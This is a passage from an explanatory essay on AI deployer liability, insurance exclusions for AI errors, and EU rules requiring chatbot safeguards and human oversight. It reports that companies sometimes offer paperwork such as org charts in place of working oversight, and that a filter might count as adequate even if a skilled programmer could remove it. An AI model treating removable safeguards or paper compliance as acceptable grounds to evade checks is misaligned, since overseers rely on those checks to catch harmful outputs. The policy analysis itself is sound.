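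New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 regulate how large developers of the most advanced models manage and report serious risks. These laws may lead to safer models or better information about them, but they don't require a shop or a bank to check what its chatbot tells customers.

### Insurance

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so a policy might cover an AI error because nothing excluded it. Insurers are now defining what they cover, and the law firm Fenwick says they exclude AI more often than they explicitly cover it.

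In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion applies even to a company's failure to notice that someone else's content was made with AI.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI broadly enough to include any system that learns from data and can create content or responses.

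General liability insurance mainly covers injury, damage to property and wrongs such as defamation. An invented 60-day return window causes none of these, so the new standard exclusions would make little difference to the furniture shop. An exclusion like Berkley's in a policy that covers professional mistakes could matter much more. Jones Day (2026) points out that cyber and other policies may still cover some AI losses.

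In July 2026, nobody knew how widely insurers would use the standard exclusions. By late August, 2,369 records of them were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Many insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, explained the exclusions to Insurance Journal. He said that AI creates risks nobody had contemplated before, and that insurers who couldn't exclude a risk might refuse the business altogether. An insurer can doubt its ability to price a risk without doubting that the customer can reduce it, so the exclusions don't prove that insurers think AI errors are uncontrollable, though a manager might read them that way.

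If an insurance policy excludes AI errors, the deployer has to pay for them itself, which gives it more reason to prevent them if it knows about the exclusion. But the exclusion applies whether or not the deployer has a good checker, so, like strict liability, it won't persuade a fatalist to buy one.

Lower premiums for safer customers would be more persuasive. If an insurer charged $12,000 a month without a checker and $3,000 with one, even a complete fatalist would save money by buying an $8,000 checker. The insurer would also want to know whether the checker worked, since the insurer would pay for any errors it missed. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects that some insurers may at least charge extra for AI risks.

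### Working safeguards or paperwork?

It is too early to judge the EU's duties for deployers of high-risk AI systems by their results, but some companies preparing for them seem to be producing paperwork. According to a commentary from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, teams asked to prove human oversight often point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the person in charge of a system can recognise a bad decision or has the authority to reverse it. This is one practitioner's observation, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

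Other AI evidence is mixed. The deepfake project adopted a code of conduct partly because GitHub required one, but the project still had no filter. Cequence's security chief had seen companies mistake a written policy for security. But Aesthetify installed two safeguards that worked in response to a consumer association's warning letter, while still denying responsibility for what its chatbot said.

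However, Aesthetify's fix dealt only with the error in the letter, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the chatbot became more accurate about prices or side effects. The company's website had also advertised other doctors who really were specialists, and a filter that blocks the word may stop the chatbot from saying so.

Research on information security gives some support for requiring safeguards. People acted on their intentions most reliably where they had to comply with rules, although the prospect of punishment only weakly affected the intentions themselves. But that research is about employees, and a company facing a regulator has more ways to look compliant.

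The difference between GitHub's demand and the letter to Aesthetify suggests that the effect of outside pressure depends largely on what the outsider can check. GitHub could see whether a code of conduct existed, while Verbraucherzentrale NRW could ask the chatbot the same questions again. A regulator that wanted working safeguards could likewise put its own test questions to a system, or ask for a month's record of blocked replies, which would be harder to fake than a chart.

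### When the answer is not to deploy

Some people would object that this discussion starts too late, because a company that can't control a system's errors should leave the system switched off rather than look for ways to live with the errors. Several of the AI researchers who wanted their companies to stop training new models held a view like this.

The usual answer is that the acceptable error rate depends on the stakes. Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a month, safeguards reduce its errors to 40, and one error in 20 does harm. If each harmful error costs a furniture shop $400, the shop loses $800 a month and may reasonably accept that. At the same rates, a chatbot that advised patients on doses would harm two people a month.

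Even then, deployers should compare the chatbot with what would happen without it. If the chatbot harms two people and the staff who now give the advice harm five in the same number of conversations, keeping it switched off harms three more people. This argument works only if the clinic has measured both rates. It is also much weaker when a single error could be catastrophic, because a low average doesn't help if the company can't survive or undo that error. For such uses, people who object to deployment are right unless the company can stop an error before it does damage.

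Deployers also tend to judge the stakes themselves, and they have a reason to judge them low. IAPP's commentary warns that "it is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis. A program that answers employees' general questions may be harmless, but the same technology could rank job applicants or route insurance claims. A company that starts with the first use and drifts into the second may never notice that its judgment of the stakes should have changed.

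Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned companies from putting an AI system on the EU market if it foreseeably and repeatably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or of children, and lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Under the EU's explanation of the ban, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". On that wording, a filter could apparently be adequate even if a very good programmer could remove it.
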